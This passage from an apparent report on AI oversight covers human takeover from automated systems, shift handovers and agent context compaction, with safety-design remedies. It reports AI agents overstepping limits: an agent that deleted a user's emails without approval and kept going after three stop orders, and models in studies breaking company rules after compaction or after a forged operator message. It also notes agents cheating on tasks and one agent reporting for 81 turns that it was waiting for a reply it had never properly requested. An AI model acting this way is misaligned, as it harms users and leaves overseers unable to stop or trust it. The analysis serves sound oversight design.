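Perez found that nothing stopped the system in about 80% of 1,213 incidents, which gives some idea of what these gaps in the law mean in practice. Of the 241 stops, private organisations, usually the developers, were responsible for 76, government agencies for 58, courts for 41 and infrastructure providers such as cloud companies for 34. An automatic cutoff within the system accounted for only 32.

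Perez also judged whether a stop would have been possible in the other 972 incidents. In 340, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the rest, nobody could have, because 506 lacked the legal or institutional authority and 126 lacked the technology. Technology was the more common gap for systems that act with little supervision, such as robots and self-driving cars. It was missing in 30 of 35 such cases, so new legal powers alone would have helped in few of them.

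The incidents come from a public database of reported harms, which is likely to miss cases where a prompt stop prevented any harm. Perez also does not count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already complete. For example, a security robot hit a small child in a shopping mall and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of use within days, but Perez counts the incident as having no stop.

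The two language models that classified the incidents agreed in 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was possible. Perez checked 24 of the harder cases on which the models agreed, and corrected the classification in five.

The split between missing authority and missing technology is even less certain, because a coding rule put deepfakes and similar content spread through online platforms in the legal category. The categories also do not cover how the 241 stopped systems returned to use, so the data cannot show how often restarting a system repeated the original harm.

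## Handing control from an AI system to a person

In a *takeover*, a person takes control from an automated system, often because the system has reached a situation it cannot handle. The person therefore tends to receive control when the task is hardest, and may have been doing something else until then. A driver may have ten seconds to take over from an automated car, whereas a company could take a day to find another model or a clerk to do Fable 5's work when Fable 5 went offline.

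### The stages of a takeover

| Stage | Automated car on a motorway | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The car recognises that its lane is closed ahead | The harness finds that a supplier's bank details have changed |
| Alert | The car sounds a warning | The harness sends a request to a clerk |
| Look | The driver looks up from a phone | The clerk opens the payment |
| Understand | The driver works out which lane is closed and where the other cars are | The clerk works out why the details changed and what the agent has already paid |
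| Decide | The driver chooses between braking and changing lanes | The clerk chooses between approving, rejecting and calling the supplier |
| Act | The driver steers into the next lane | The clerk rejects the payment |
| Stabilise | The driver settles at a safe speed and distance | The clerk checks that no copy of the payment is still in the queue |

The takeover succeeds only if these stages fit into the time available:

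time until harm > detection time + alert time + understanding time + action time

The clock starts when the problem first becomes detectable. Understanding time includes looking and deciding, and action time includes stabilising.

Suppose a car is travelling at 130 km/h (36.1 metres per second) and its sensors can first detect a closed lane from 450 metres away. The car will reach the closure in about 12.5 seconds. It takes 1.5 seconds to recognise the closure and 1 second to get the driver's attention, which leaves about ten seconds. If the driver needs 5 seconds to understand and decide, and 4 seconds to change lanes and settle, about one second remains. A driver who needs 1.3 seconds longer because they are holding a phone will reach the closure before completing the manoeuvre.

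### How quickly drivers take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. On average, drivers took 2.72 seconds to brake, steer or press a button after a warning or a critical event. Averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The drivers with the longest average had a 60-second countdown, so they were probably slow more because they were not in a hurry than because they could not respond sooner.

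Comparisons within the same study give a better idea of what makes drivers faster or slower:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 seconds |
| Having a longer time budget | +1.35 seconds |
| Having had their eyes closed | +1.19 seconds |
| Doing a visual task with their hands free | +0.29 seconds |
| Having already taken over once in the experiment | −1.00 second |
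| Receiving a sound or vibration instead of only a visual warning | −1.41 seconds |

The figures for closed eyes and for the type of warning each come from five or fewer studies. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

These are averages, and car designers also have to allow for slow drivers. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individual drivers could take much longer, and that collisions are outliers. They also note that the analysis covers how soon drivers took over, not how well. A driver may brake after two seconds without knowing why the car gave a warning.

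A driver can take over quickly and still drive poorly. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that shorter takeover times went with harsher acceleration, more variation in lane position and moderately more crashes. This does not show that reacting quickly causes crashes, since a dangerous situation could produce both. The two reviews also differ on the effect of traffic. Drivers took over faster in heavier traffic in the 51 studies, but took about half a second longer when there was traffic in the studies that Zhang and colleagues compared.

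In a recent simulator experiment on takeover quality, *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), 38 drivers took over when a pedestrian entered the road or a crashed car blocked a lane. Beforehand, the drivers held a conversation, did a memory task or did nothing. They took about 15 seconds to deal with the pedestrian and about 6.5 seconds less to deal with the crashed car. Neither the conversation nor the memory task measurably changed these times.

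This does not show that distraction is harmless, because the researchers started timing at the driver's first input and so left out any delay before it. Both tasks were also spoken, which left the drivers' eyes and hands free. The drivers' own ratings were a poor guide to their readiness. After the memory task, they rated the takeover as less demanding and their performance as better than after no task, although they controlled the car about equally well.

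In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) tested 57 drivers at 100 km/h. The car warned them seven seconds before it would reach a collision ahead, and all of them avoided it. In denser traffic they braked harder and came closer to hitting something. Drivers who had five or six seconds left after resuming control performed best, with little difference between the two.

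Liang and colleagues conclude that a car should aim to leave drivers about this much time. But every driver in the experiment had the same seven seconds, so those with the most time left were the ones who had reacted fastest. A slow driver given an earlier warning might not do as well as they did. The experiment also couldn't test what happens when drivers have more than seven seconds left.

### Hands on the wheel without understanding

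A driver can have their hands on the steering wheel without noticing a hazard ahead. In 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) described 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, struck vehicles at emergency or roadwork scenes. Where video was available, the scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds before impact. In all 11 crashes with detailed data, the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel, but no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact.

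A sensor in the steering wheel checks only that the driver can act. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is better, but someone can look at the road and still misjudge the situation. Testing understanding directly is harder. A car could ask the driver to name the hazard, but answering would take time needed to avoid it.

### What happens if the driver does not respond

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that drive themselves in their lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and separate opposing traffic. According to the United Nations treaty record, the regulation first took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties. It sets out the following sequence:

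1. The car demands that the driver take over, and continues to drive. It also shuts off any films or other entertainment on its own displays.
2. Within four seconds, it makes the warning more insistent.
3. If the driver has not taken over, it begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, but no sooner than ten seconds after the first demand. It turns on its hazard lights and normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s².
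4. Once it has stopped, it stays there until someone moves it manually. The driver cannot use the automated system again until the next engine start.

As an exception, the car may begin the manoeuvre immediately if it has a severe fault. It should stop where the risk is lowest, which may be in its own lane if it cannot change lanes.

At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in the ten seconds and another 163 while braking at 4 m/s², so it needs about 524 metres to stop if it doesn't slow down earlier. If the car knows about an event in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must give the warning early enough to stop before it gets there.

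However, if the car first detects debris on the road from 250 metres away, it will reach the debris in about seven seconds, before the manoeuvre would begin. The car must therefore avoid the collision itself. Braking at 5 m/s² would stop it within about 130 metres. The regulation relies on the car in such cases and does not assume that the driver will respond.

The car also has to monitor whether the driver is available. It must detect at least two signs of this, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the past 30 seconds. If it doesn't, it warns the driver, and within 15 seconds of the warning it demands that the driver take over. A driver who falls asleep could therefore travel for almost a minute, or about 2 km, before the car begins to stop. This is acceptable only if the car can drive safely for that whole time.

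After the driver takes hold of the wheel, the car must also confirm that they are attentive, for example that they are looking at the road or the mirrors, before it ends its demand to take over. This confirmation is not needed if the driver overrides the system by steering, braking or accelerating. The rule is stricter than checking only for hands on the wheel, but a startled driver can still override the system without understanding the hazard.

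In June, the United Nations approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of them, draft Regulation 185, had not taken effect by early December. It will count as adopted unless enough countries object during a six-month period ending in late January 2027, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026).

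According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, the new UN rules on automated driving distinguish features that need a person to take over from features that do not. If a feature needs a person, the car must check that this person is ready before transferring control, and bring itself to a safe condition if nobody responds. In its response, *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA warns against underestimating the demands on people expected to supervise these systems.

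### Mode confusion

*Mode confusion* occurs when people misjudge who or what is in control, or what the system will do in its current mode. This happens easily in cars because two systems can feel the same to the driver but divide responsibility differently. A car approved under UN Regulation 157 drives itself until the takeover is complete. UN Regulation 171 covers systems that can help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible throughout.

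People can also change modes by accident. NHTSA's Autopilot investigation, which closed in 2024, identified 111 crashes in which a car left the road after the driver had inadvertently switched off the automatic steering. The drivers may still have expected the car to steer itself around the next bend.

The problem is much older than AI. In 1967 the supertanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall. Harel's *AI Challenges in Emergency Control Design* describes how the crew tried to switch from the autopilot to manual steering but selected an unfamiliar mode that disconnected the wheel from the rudder, so neither the autopilot nor the captain was steering.

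Air France 447 is the best-known case in aviation. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its airspeed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, and one of the two co-pilots took the controls almost immediately. This was an excellent takeover by response time, the measure used in driving experiments.

When the aircraft lost reliable airspeed readings, its flight controls also switched to a mode without the normal protection against a *stall*, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The co-pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, stalled and began to fall. The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

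The crew had some notice of the change, because one co-pilot read out the message about the lost protections. Nobody can establish whether the pilot at the controls was still relying on them. The stall warning added to the confusion by stopping when the measured airspeed became very low and sounding again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

One precaution is to limit the modes a person can end up in. Under Regulation 157, when a driver switches off a car's automated system, the car must not change automatically to another system that continuously steers or controls speed. The driver then has full control, apart from emergency aids and a temporary steering correction. This makes the takeover more abrupt but leaves less doubt about who is driving.

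### Who was in control at impact

In the 16 Tesla crashes that NHTSA described in 2022, Autopilot gave up control on average less than one second before impact. An average driver takes 2.72 seconds to respond, so a person who receives control that late usually cannot prevent the crash.

This finding shows why accident statistics should not attribute a crash to the driver or the system based on which had control at the moment of impact. It does not show that Tesla designed Autopilot to avoid blame, because a driver's last-second braking can switch off an assistance system, and a system may also disengage when it can no longer handle the conditions.

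Suppose automated systems and human drivers each cover 10 million km, and the systems have 10 crashes while the human drivers have 20, twice as many. If the systems disengage just before impact in 4 of their 10 crashes, a count that assigns each crash to whichever was in control at impact gives the systems 6 crashes and the human drivers 24. The human crash rate then appears to be four times the automated rate instead of twice.

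A common remedy is to count every crash that happens within a set time after automation was in use. Tesla has used five seconds in its statistics, and NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. Either would include a crash in which the system disengaged one second before impact. A long period can include unrelated crashes, such as one caused by a driver's mistake 20 seconds after switching off the system. A short period can miss a crash in which the driver took over eight seconds before impact and never regained an understanding of the road.

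For this reason, investigators need a timeline as well as a count. It should record when the hazard became detectable, when the system gave its warning and when each party had control. Regulation 157 requires cars to store data about interactions between the automated system and the driver, and these data supply part of the timeline.

### Losing the skill to take over

People who rarely do a task may become worse at it, yet they have to take over when the automation fails. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as one of the "ironies of automation".

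Recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can highlight possible *adenomas*, growths that may become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced such a system. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 procedures before the introduction and 22.4% of the 648 after it.

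The fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients, but the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who had never used the AI, so something else could have caused the fall. Critics pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that each of these doctors had practised more than 2,000 times.

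Another result suggests that something besides lost skill was involved. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of procedures in the second period, a lower rate than without it in the first. Differences in patients or workload could explain this, but doctors could also have become less attentive in general. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then test both groups without it.

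Pilots seem to lose some skills more than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. If this is true more widely, testing only whether people can still operate the controls will miss much of the skill they have lost.

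### Approving and resuming an agent's work

A clerk who approves the invoice agent's payments takes over one decision at a time. The clerk usually has plenty of time, because the harness can hold a payment until the clerk answers. Understanding each request is harder, especially when there are many and almost all are harmless.

Suppose the agent sends the clerk 200 requests a day, and the clerk spends 30 seconds on each, or 100 minutes in total. Thirty seconds is little time to notice that a supplier's new bank account belongs to someone else. If the harness sends only the ten most suspicious payments, the clerk can spend ten minutes on each in the same 100 minutes. But a fraudulent payment that does not look suspicious will go through unchecked.

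Few studies have directly examined how well people take over from software agents, but usage data give some idea of how people supervise them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent let it act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. They may have learned to watch for problems instead of approving every step. The data do not show how many harmful actions either group missed.

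Before resuming a stopped agent, a person has to regain an understanding of its work, which is harder when the screen shows only a "resume" button. The person has only as long as the agent can stay in its safe state.

### When the risk of a takeover is acceptable

Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, argue that a nuclear plant should share control with AI only if transfers between the AI and people, in either direction, carry an acceptable risk. They cite Arkansas Nuclear One, where a transfer of control rods from automatic to manual control was not properly completed in 2010 and the reactor's power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds.

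They propose four steps to show that the risk is acceptable:

1. Use STPA to find out how a transfer could go wrong, and address the causes.
2. Apply established good practice, including industry standards.
3. Add safety margins and independent layers of protection, because the analysis will have missed something.
4. If necessary, calculate the probability of an accident and compare it with a numerical limit.

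The first three steps follow the British principle that a risk must be *as low as reasonably practicable*. An operator must keep adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The fourth step may be needed because even the lowest reasonably practicable risk may be too high.

The system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) covers failures by both the person and the machine. The person may take over without knowing the reactor's state, or may not complete the takeover. The machine may request help too late, or stop monitoring for danger before the person has full control. For cars, Regulation 157 addresses the last failure by requiring the car to keep driving itself while it warns the driver to take over.

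The argument gives a persuasive condition for using automation, since a system that works well alone can still be dangerous for a person to take over. But Mascherona and colleagues analysed a generic design rather than a particular plant, and suggest automated reactor startup as a case to study next. The fourth step would also need data on how often people fail to take over, which cannot be obtained from driving-simulator averages.

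### Comparing the remedies

Warning people earlier gives them more time to understand the situation. In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, a driver who took three seconds to resume control typically wanted a warning about 8.7 seconds before the hazard, instead of seven. They propose setting the warning time by predicting how long each driver will take to resume control and adding a fixed margin. This matched drivers' stated preferences better than a fixed seven seconds did, but no driver has tried it yet.

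However, a system cannot warn about something it has not detected, and looking further ahead to warn earlier may produce more false alarms. People may also put off responding to an early warning. Liang and colleagues cite a study of two-stage warnings in which drivers preferred seven seconds between the stages, and paid more attention to their other task when the interval was nine seconds. An alternative is to keep drivers informed before any warning. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) explores using vibrations to tell distracted drivers about road conditions. Takeover warnings usually combine several kinds of signal, so drivers should be less likely to mistake vibration alone for one.

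**Gradual transfer** lets a person regain a feel for the controls while the system still helps. Regulation 157 allows a car to reduce its steering support gradually after the driver takes over. But the person and the system are both in control during the transfer, and each may leave a correction to the other. Gradual transfer therefore works best for small steering corrections and worst for decisions that only one party should make, such as whether to send a payment.

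**Regular manual practice** helps counter the loss of skill. In one experiment, drivers responded one second faster when they took over again, but because both takeovers were in the same experiment, the result does not show how long the benefit lasts. Practice should include the failures people will face. The co-pilots of Air France 447, for example, had not been trained to fly manually at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings.

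Practising without AI on real work can make the results worse. If AI helps doctors find more adenomas, then in each colonoscopy they perform without it for practice, they may miss one they would otherwise have found. Simulators and recorded cases avoid this, but may be less realistic. For example, a company could have its clerks process last month's invoices without the agent, then compare their decisions with the known results.

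**Not relying on a takeover** means designing the system to reach a safe state even if nobody responds. Robotaxis already operate without a driver, though they may ask remote assistants for advice. Other systems can transfer control to an automatic backup. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal for guidance on the new UN rules, says a car should aim to stop in a safe place whether or not its design includes a person who can take over.

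This is the best remedy to start with when the system can stop safely, because safety no longer depends on the slowest response. The other remedies can then make a successful takeover more likely. If nobody answers the invoice agent's request, the agent holds the payment and passes it to a second clerk before the due date. But the automatic response must work even when the rest of the system is failing, and a car that stops in a motorway lane has replaced one danger with another. An aircraft at 35,000 feet cannot stop, so its crew must be able to fly it when the autopilot disconnects.

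## Handing work between operators, shifts and agents

A person who takes over in an emergency usually has little time. A planned handover, such as a shift change, normally allows more time, and the greater danger is that the incoming person or agent never learns something the outgoing one knew.

### What a handover should include

At the end of a shift, the invoice agent's supervisor has six things to pass on:

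| Item | Example | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | The agent has paid 60 of today's 100 invoices | The supervisor reads the number from an outdated screen |
| Unfinished actions | A $4,000 payment has no confirmation | The report lists only completed work |
| Limits and approvals | Payments above $5,000 need approval, and the manager has approved one of $7,200 | One approval turns into "large payments are fine" |
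| Disabled safeguards | The monitor has been off since 2 p.m. | The outgoing team has got used to working without it |
| Known uncertainties | A supplier's new bank account looks suspicious | The supervisor has no proof and leaves it out |
| Responsibility | The evening supervisor takes charge at 6:20 p.m. | Each supervisor assumes that the other is in charge |

Most status reports cover the first item, because it describes progress. The other items are easier to omit, since they mostly concern things that have not happened, must not happen or might be wrong. At Bayer, the night shift did not tell the day shift that it had opened the feed valve by hand.

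### Evidence from hospitals

Hospital handovers are the best-measured example of handovers between people. The I-PASS method divides them into five parts: the severity of the illness, a summary of the patient, a list of actions, contingency plans, and a synthesis in which the incoming doctor restates the main points. It has no separate part for disabled safeguards or for the moment when responsibility passes to the incoming doctor.

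*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) compares error counts at nine hospitals from the six months before and the six months after they introduced I-PASS for trainee doctors on children's wards. Both periods covered the same time of year. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions (23%), and preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3 (30%). Harm that was not due to an error stayed at about 3 per 100, which makes it less likely that the patients were healthier in the second period. Spoken handovers took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before.

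No hospitals in the study kept their old methods throughout, so something else could have contributed to the improvement. The nurses who looked for errors knew which period they were in, although the doctors who classified the errors did not. Errors did not fall significantly at three of the nine hospitals, even though handovers improved at all of them. Medication errors, the largest category, barely changed. The hospitals introduced training, observation and new forms together, so the study can't show how much the restating helped.

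Starmer, Spector and O'Toole extended the test to 32 hospitals, including adult wards, in *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (2023). They found that incoming doctors restated the information in 83% of spoken handovers, up from 31%. Major harm related to handovers fell from 1.7 to 0.9 events per doctor per year. These harm figures are weaker evidence than a search of patients' records, because the doctors reported the events themselves in a survey with a 58.6% response rate, according to ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022).

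Improvements in handovers can fade. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* (Tufts, Damron and Flesher, 2020) describes a children's department where doctors had come to follow I-PASS less closely. Even after a new handover tool and retraining, the doctors restated the information in only 37% of handovers and mentioned the severity of the illness in 13%. Better handovers also don't guarantee a measurable benefit to patients. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) reports that handovers were still better 18 months later, but readmissions had not changed significantly.

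### Supervising AI systems in shifts

We found no comparable measurements for people who supervise AI systems in shifts. The number of agents probably makes handover harder. A supervisor who spent 2.5 minutes on each of 40 agents would need 100 minutes. Covering only the five agents with something unusual would take about 12 minutes, but would miss any problem the supervisor had not noticed. The harness should therefore list the exceptions from its own records, including unconfirmed payments, unanswered requests and monitors that are off. The supervisor can then add suspicions that the records do not contain.

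Agents also keep working while their supervisors hand over, so if a handover takes 12 minutes, the status of the first agent discussed may be out of date by the end. The harness can reduce this problem by holding any action that needs approval until the handover is complete.

### How an agent loses an instruction

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, known as its *context window*. When a long task fills the window, the harness usually asks the model to summarise its work, discards the original text and continues from the summary. Developers call this *compaction*. It is a handover from the agent to itself, and the operator may not know it has happened. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models averaged between 15 and 28 compactions per run under a low limit on the context window. The invoice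 agent's table of states has no row for this transition and needs one.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, she explained that this had worked on a small test inbox, but the size of her real inbox triggered compaction, which lost the instruction. The agent began deleting emails. Her screenshot shows that she ordered it three times between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. to stop, but it carried on. She had to run to her computer to stop it.

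The evidence for this incident is Yue's posts and screenshot, which news reports such as Ahmed's *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (2026) rely on. Accounts of the damage differ. A conference speaker quoted by Ahmed said the agent deleted the entire inbox, while an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) refers to hundreds of emails. Yue diagnosed the cause herself. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier removed instructions telling the agent to be proactive, and thought she might have missed one.

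Experiments show that compaction can cause this kind of failure. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, gave an open model from OpenAI a similar inbox and nearly the same instruction. In 100 sessions, it never deleted an email without approval before compaction, but did so in 30 sessions afterwards. These were 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) whose summary had lost the instruction and two of the 25 whose summary had kept it. When the user repeated the instruction straight after compaction, the total fell from 30 to 13, so an agent can still break an instruction that is in its context.

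*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on nine tasks, each with a rule such as not emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke a rule while the full text was visible. After one compaction, which replaced that text with a summary, models broke the rule in 30% of runs, from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5. They broke company-specific rules far more often than general safety norms, such as protecting personal data, which models often follow without being told. Chen deliberately kept the summaries short. In a test of different lengths, summaries of up to 300 words kept 88% of the rules, but those of up to 15 words kept only 23%.

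Other measurements of how many instructions survive vary widely:

| Study | Instructions | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One instruction placed in a long history | 17% on average |
| Wang and colleagues | Instructions in real reports of software problems | 29% at most |
| Salle and colleagues | What to build, in real coding sessions | 94% |
| Salle and colleagues | How to work, in the same sessions | 64% |
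| Salle and colleagues | What not to do or touch, in the same sessions | 63% |
| Salle and colleagues | Three rules against cheating, after one compaction | About 69% |
| Salle and colleagues | The same three rules, after ten compactions | About 36% |

Wang and colleagues probably got lower figures because they mostly tested smaller models and usually placed the instruction at the start of about 100,000 tokens (word fragments) of other text. Results also varied by model. In the tests with three rules, Claude Opus 4.6 lost an average of 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.7. Newer models have since replaced both and may do better.

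Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task and leaves out constraints because it can continue without them. The models dropped constraints even though the summarising prompt explicitly asked for them. For two of the models, more frequent compaction barely changed the task scores, so a company that tests only whether its agent finishes the work would not notice the loss. The study does not show that losing constraints caused cheating, because the agents that cheated started before the first compaction.

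### New sessions, other agents and other models

An agent that works for months also passes information from one session to the next, often as stored summaries. Ding and colleagues warn that an old summary can override newer evidence because the agent's memory search ranks it higher. Condensing the memory can also remove an exact date or identifier. For example, "this supplier accepts late payment" is dangerous without the date the arrangement ends.

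The evidence on delegation between agents is less direct. Mraz and colleagues describe a coding project in which one agent removes part of a program and a second agent, starting after the first has finished, writes code that still depends on it. Each agent completes its task, but the combined program fails its tests. The second agent needed to know what the first had changed, but it was told only that the first had finished.

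A handover should assign each open question to someone, because even complete information does not help if nobody acts on it. In 72% of the 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on that evidence.

Neither study measured how often agents pass on safety rules when they delegate. The rates for compaction may not apply, because a delegating agent writes a brief for part of the task rather than a summary of the whole. But a brief can also omit a rule.

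When a company moves a task to a different model, the new model may start from a summary written by the old one. Chen tested this by having three models continue from each other's summaries. The table shows the share of runs in which the continuing model broke a company rule, out of 15 runs per combination.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek V4 Flash continues | GLM-5.1 continues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 continues |
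|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM-5.1 rarely broke a rule after reading its own summary, but it broke one in about half of the runs when either of the other two models had written the summary. Replacing an agent with a more careful model may therefore not help if the old model writes the handover summary. Giving the new model the original instructions is safer.

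### Turning a summary into a record

Suppose a manager asks an agent to delete messages more than a year old from the accounts mailbox, but to get approval first and never delete anything from the tax office. The agent finds 1,200 old messages, and the manager approves a first list of 300. The agent has deleted 180 and is waiting for confirmation of another 20 when its context window fills up. The summary reads: "Delete old messages. 180 of 1,200 done. Continue with the rest."

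An agent that follows this summary will delete 900 messages without approval. A structured record would keep the missing information:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Delete messages more than a year old from the accounts mailbox |
| Current state | 180 messages deleted |
| Unfinished actions | 100 approved messages not yet deleted, and 20 deletions without confirmation |
| Limits, in the manager's words | "Delete only after I approve the list. Never delete anything from the tax office." |
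| Approvals | First list: 300 messages, approved on 3 December. Second list: 900 messages, not approved |
| Disabled safeguards | The recycle bin is off, so deletion is permanent |
| Uncertainties | The tax office may have used another address before March |
| Responsibility | The first agent, until the second accepts this record |

The harness should reject a record with a blank field. If no safeguards are disabled, the entry should be "none", because a blank could also mean that nobody checked.

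A model that fills in the record can still omit a limit, just as it can when it writes a summary. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by having a separate small model read each user message and add any lasting instructions to a list, which the harness attached to the summary. This kept more than 90% of the instructions. The record can also go out of date, for example if the manager withdraws the approval an hour later.

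An agent may also believe a false update. Chen had the harness repeat the original rule after every compaction, which reduced violations to zero in the main tests. But when a later message falsely claimed to come from the operator and cancelled the rule, agents broke it in 17% of runs. Labelling the rule as impossible to override in conversation only reduced this to 10%. The harness therefore needs to receive rule changes through a separate channel that messages in the agent's context cannot imitate.

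### Summaries, records and outside limits

A free-text summary can still usefully explain why the agent chose a method or what made it suspicious. But if the summary leaves out a limit, the reader may not notice that it is missing.

A fixed record makes gaps easier to see, and *read-back*, in which the receiver restates the information, can reveal misunderstandings. But a language model can repeat a rule and then break it, so a practical test is better. Before the second agent starts work, the harness could give it five messages and ask which ones it may delete. If the agent picks one from the unapproved list, the harness keeps it from starting. An agent that passes may still break the rule an hour later.

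Enforcing the limit outside the model gives the strongest protection. If the mail server deletes only messages on an approved list, the agent can't delete the other 900, even if the summary omits the limit. The server must apply the same limit to every agent that takes over the task, including helpers with their own credentials. The summary still needs to include the limit, or the agent may treat each refusal as a fault and try another way to delete the messages.

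A server can't easily check some rules, such as "explain each change before you make it". Instructions about how to work were also among those that summaries most often omitted in real coding sessions. A sensible combination is to use controls outside the model to enforce limits on irreversible actions, keep the other limits in a record, and use free text for explanations.

### When responsibility moves

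Suppose the day supervisor sends a handover note at 6:00 p.m. and leaves, but the evening supervisor doesn't arrive until 6:20. At 6:05, the invoice agent asks for approval of an urgent payment, and nobody answers because neither supervisor believes they are in charge. It can also happen that both believe they are in charge, and the day supervisor approves by phone a payment that the evening supervisor has rejected.

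The basic remedy is to transfer responsibility only when the receiver acknowledges it, not just when the sender leaves a note. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent in a simulated company that needed information from a colleague but sent the question to someone else by mistake. It then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. With an acknowledgement rule and a time limit, the agent would have remained responsible for getting an answer and would have had to try again when the time ran out.

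An acknowledgement can also get lost. If the evening supervisor accepts but the message never arrives, both supervisors believe they are in charge. Confirming the acknowledgement doesn't solve this, because the confirmation can get lost too. It is better to have one shared record that determines who is in charge:

1. The day supervisor offers the shift in the record.
2. The evening supervisor reads the handover, asks questions and restates the limits and unfinished actions.
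3. The evening supervisor accepts the shift in the record. In the same step, the harness transfers the right to approve payments and changes the shift number from 41 to 42.
4. The gateway to the bank rejects any later approval with the number 41.
5. The day supervisor leaves after checking that the record names the evening supervisor.

The same numbering works for agents. If an old copy of an agent becomes active again after its replacement has taken over, the gateway rejects its payments because they have the old number. Stop commands should be exempt from this check, so that either supervisor can pause the invoice agent during the handover.

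If nobody accepts the shift within, say, 15 minutes, the day supervisor stays in charge and the harness alerts a deputy. An outgoing agent that has crashed cannot stay in charge, so agents should have to renew their claim to a task every minute. If an agent fails to renew its claim, the harness takes over and holds new payments until a replacement accepts the task.

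## Switching between safety layers

A shift change can take several minutes, but an automatic safeguard may have to take control in a fraction of a second. Control engineers have studied such switches for decades, mostly in vehicles and other machines, and can prove that some are safe. AI services switch between safeguards in similar ways, but without comparable proofs.

### A capable controller with a simple backup

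*Simplex* is a design for using a controller that nobody can prove safe. The capable but unverified controller, such as a neural network that steers a delivery robot, is normally in control. A simpler backup, which engineers have verified in advance, can return the robot to its path or stop it. A monitor checks the capable controller's next action and switches to the backup if that action could be dangerous. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes the design as already 20 years old.

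*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the backup only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again. It does not have to do the same job as the capable controller. For example, a backup that parks a delivery robot instead of completing the delivery is much easier to verify.

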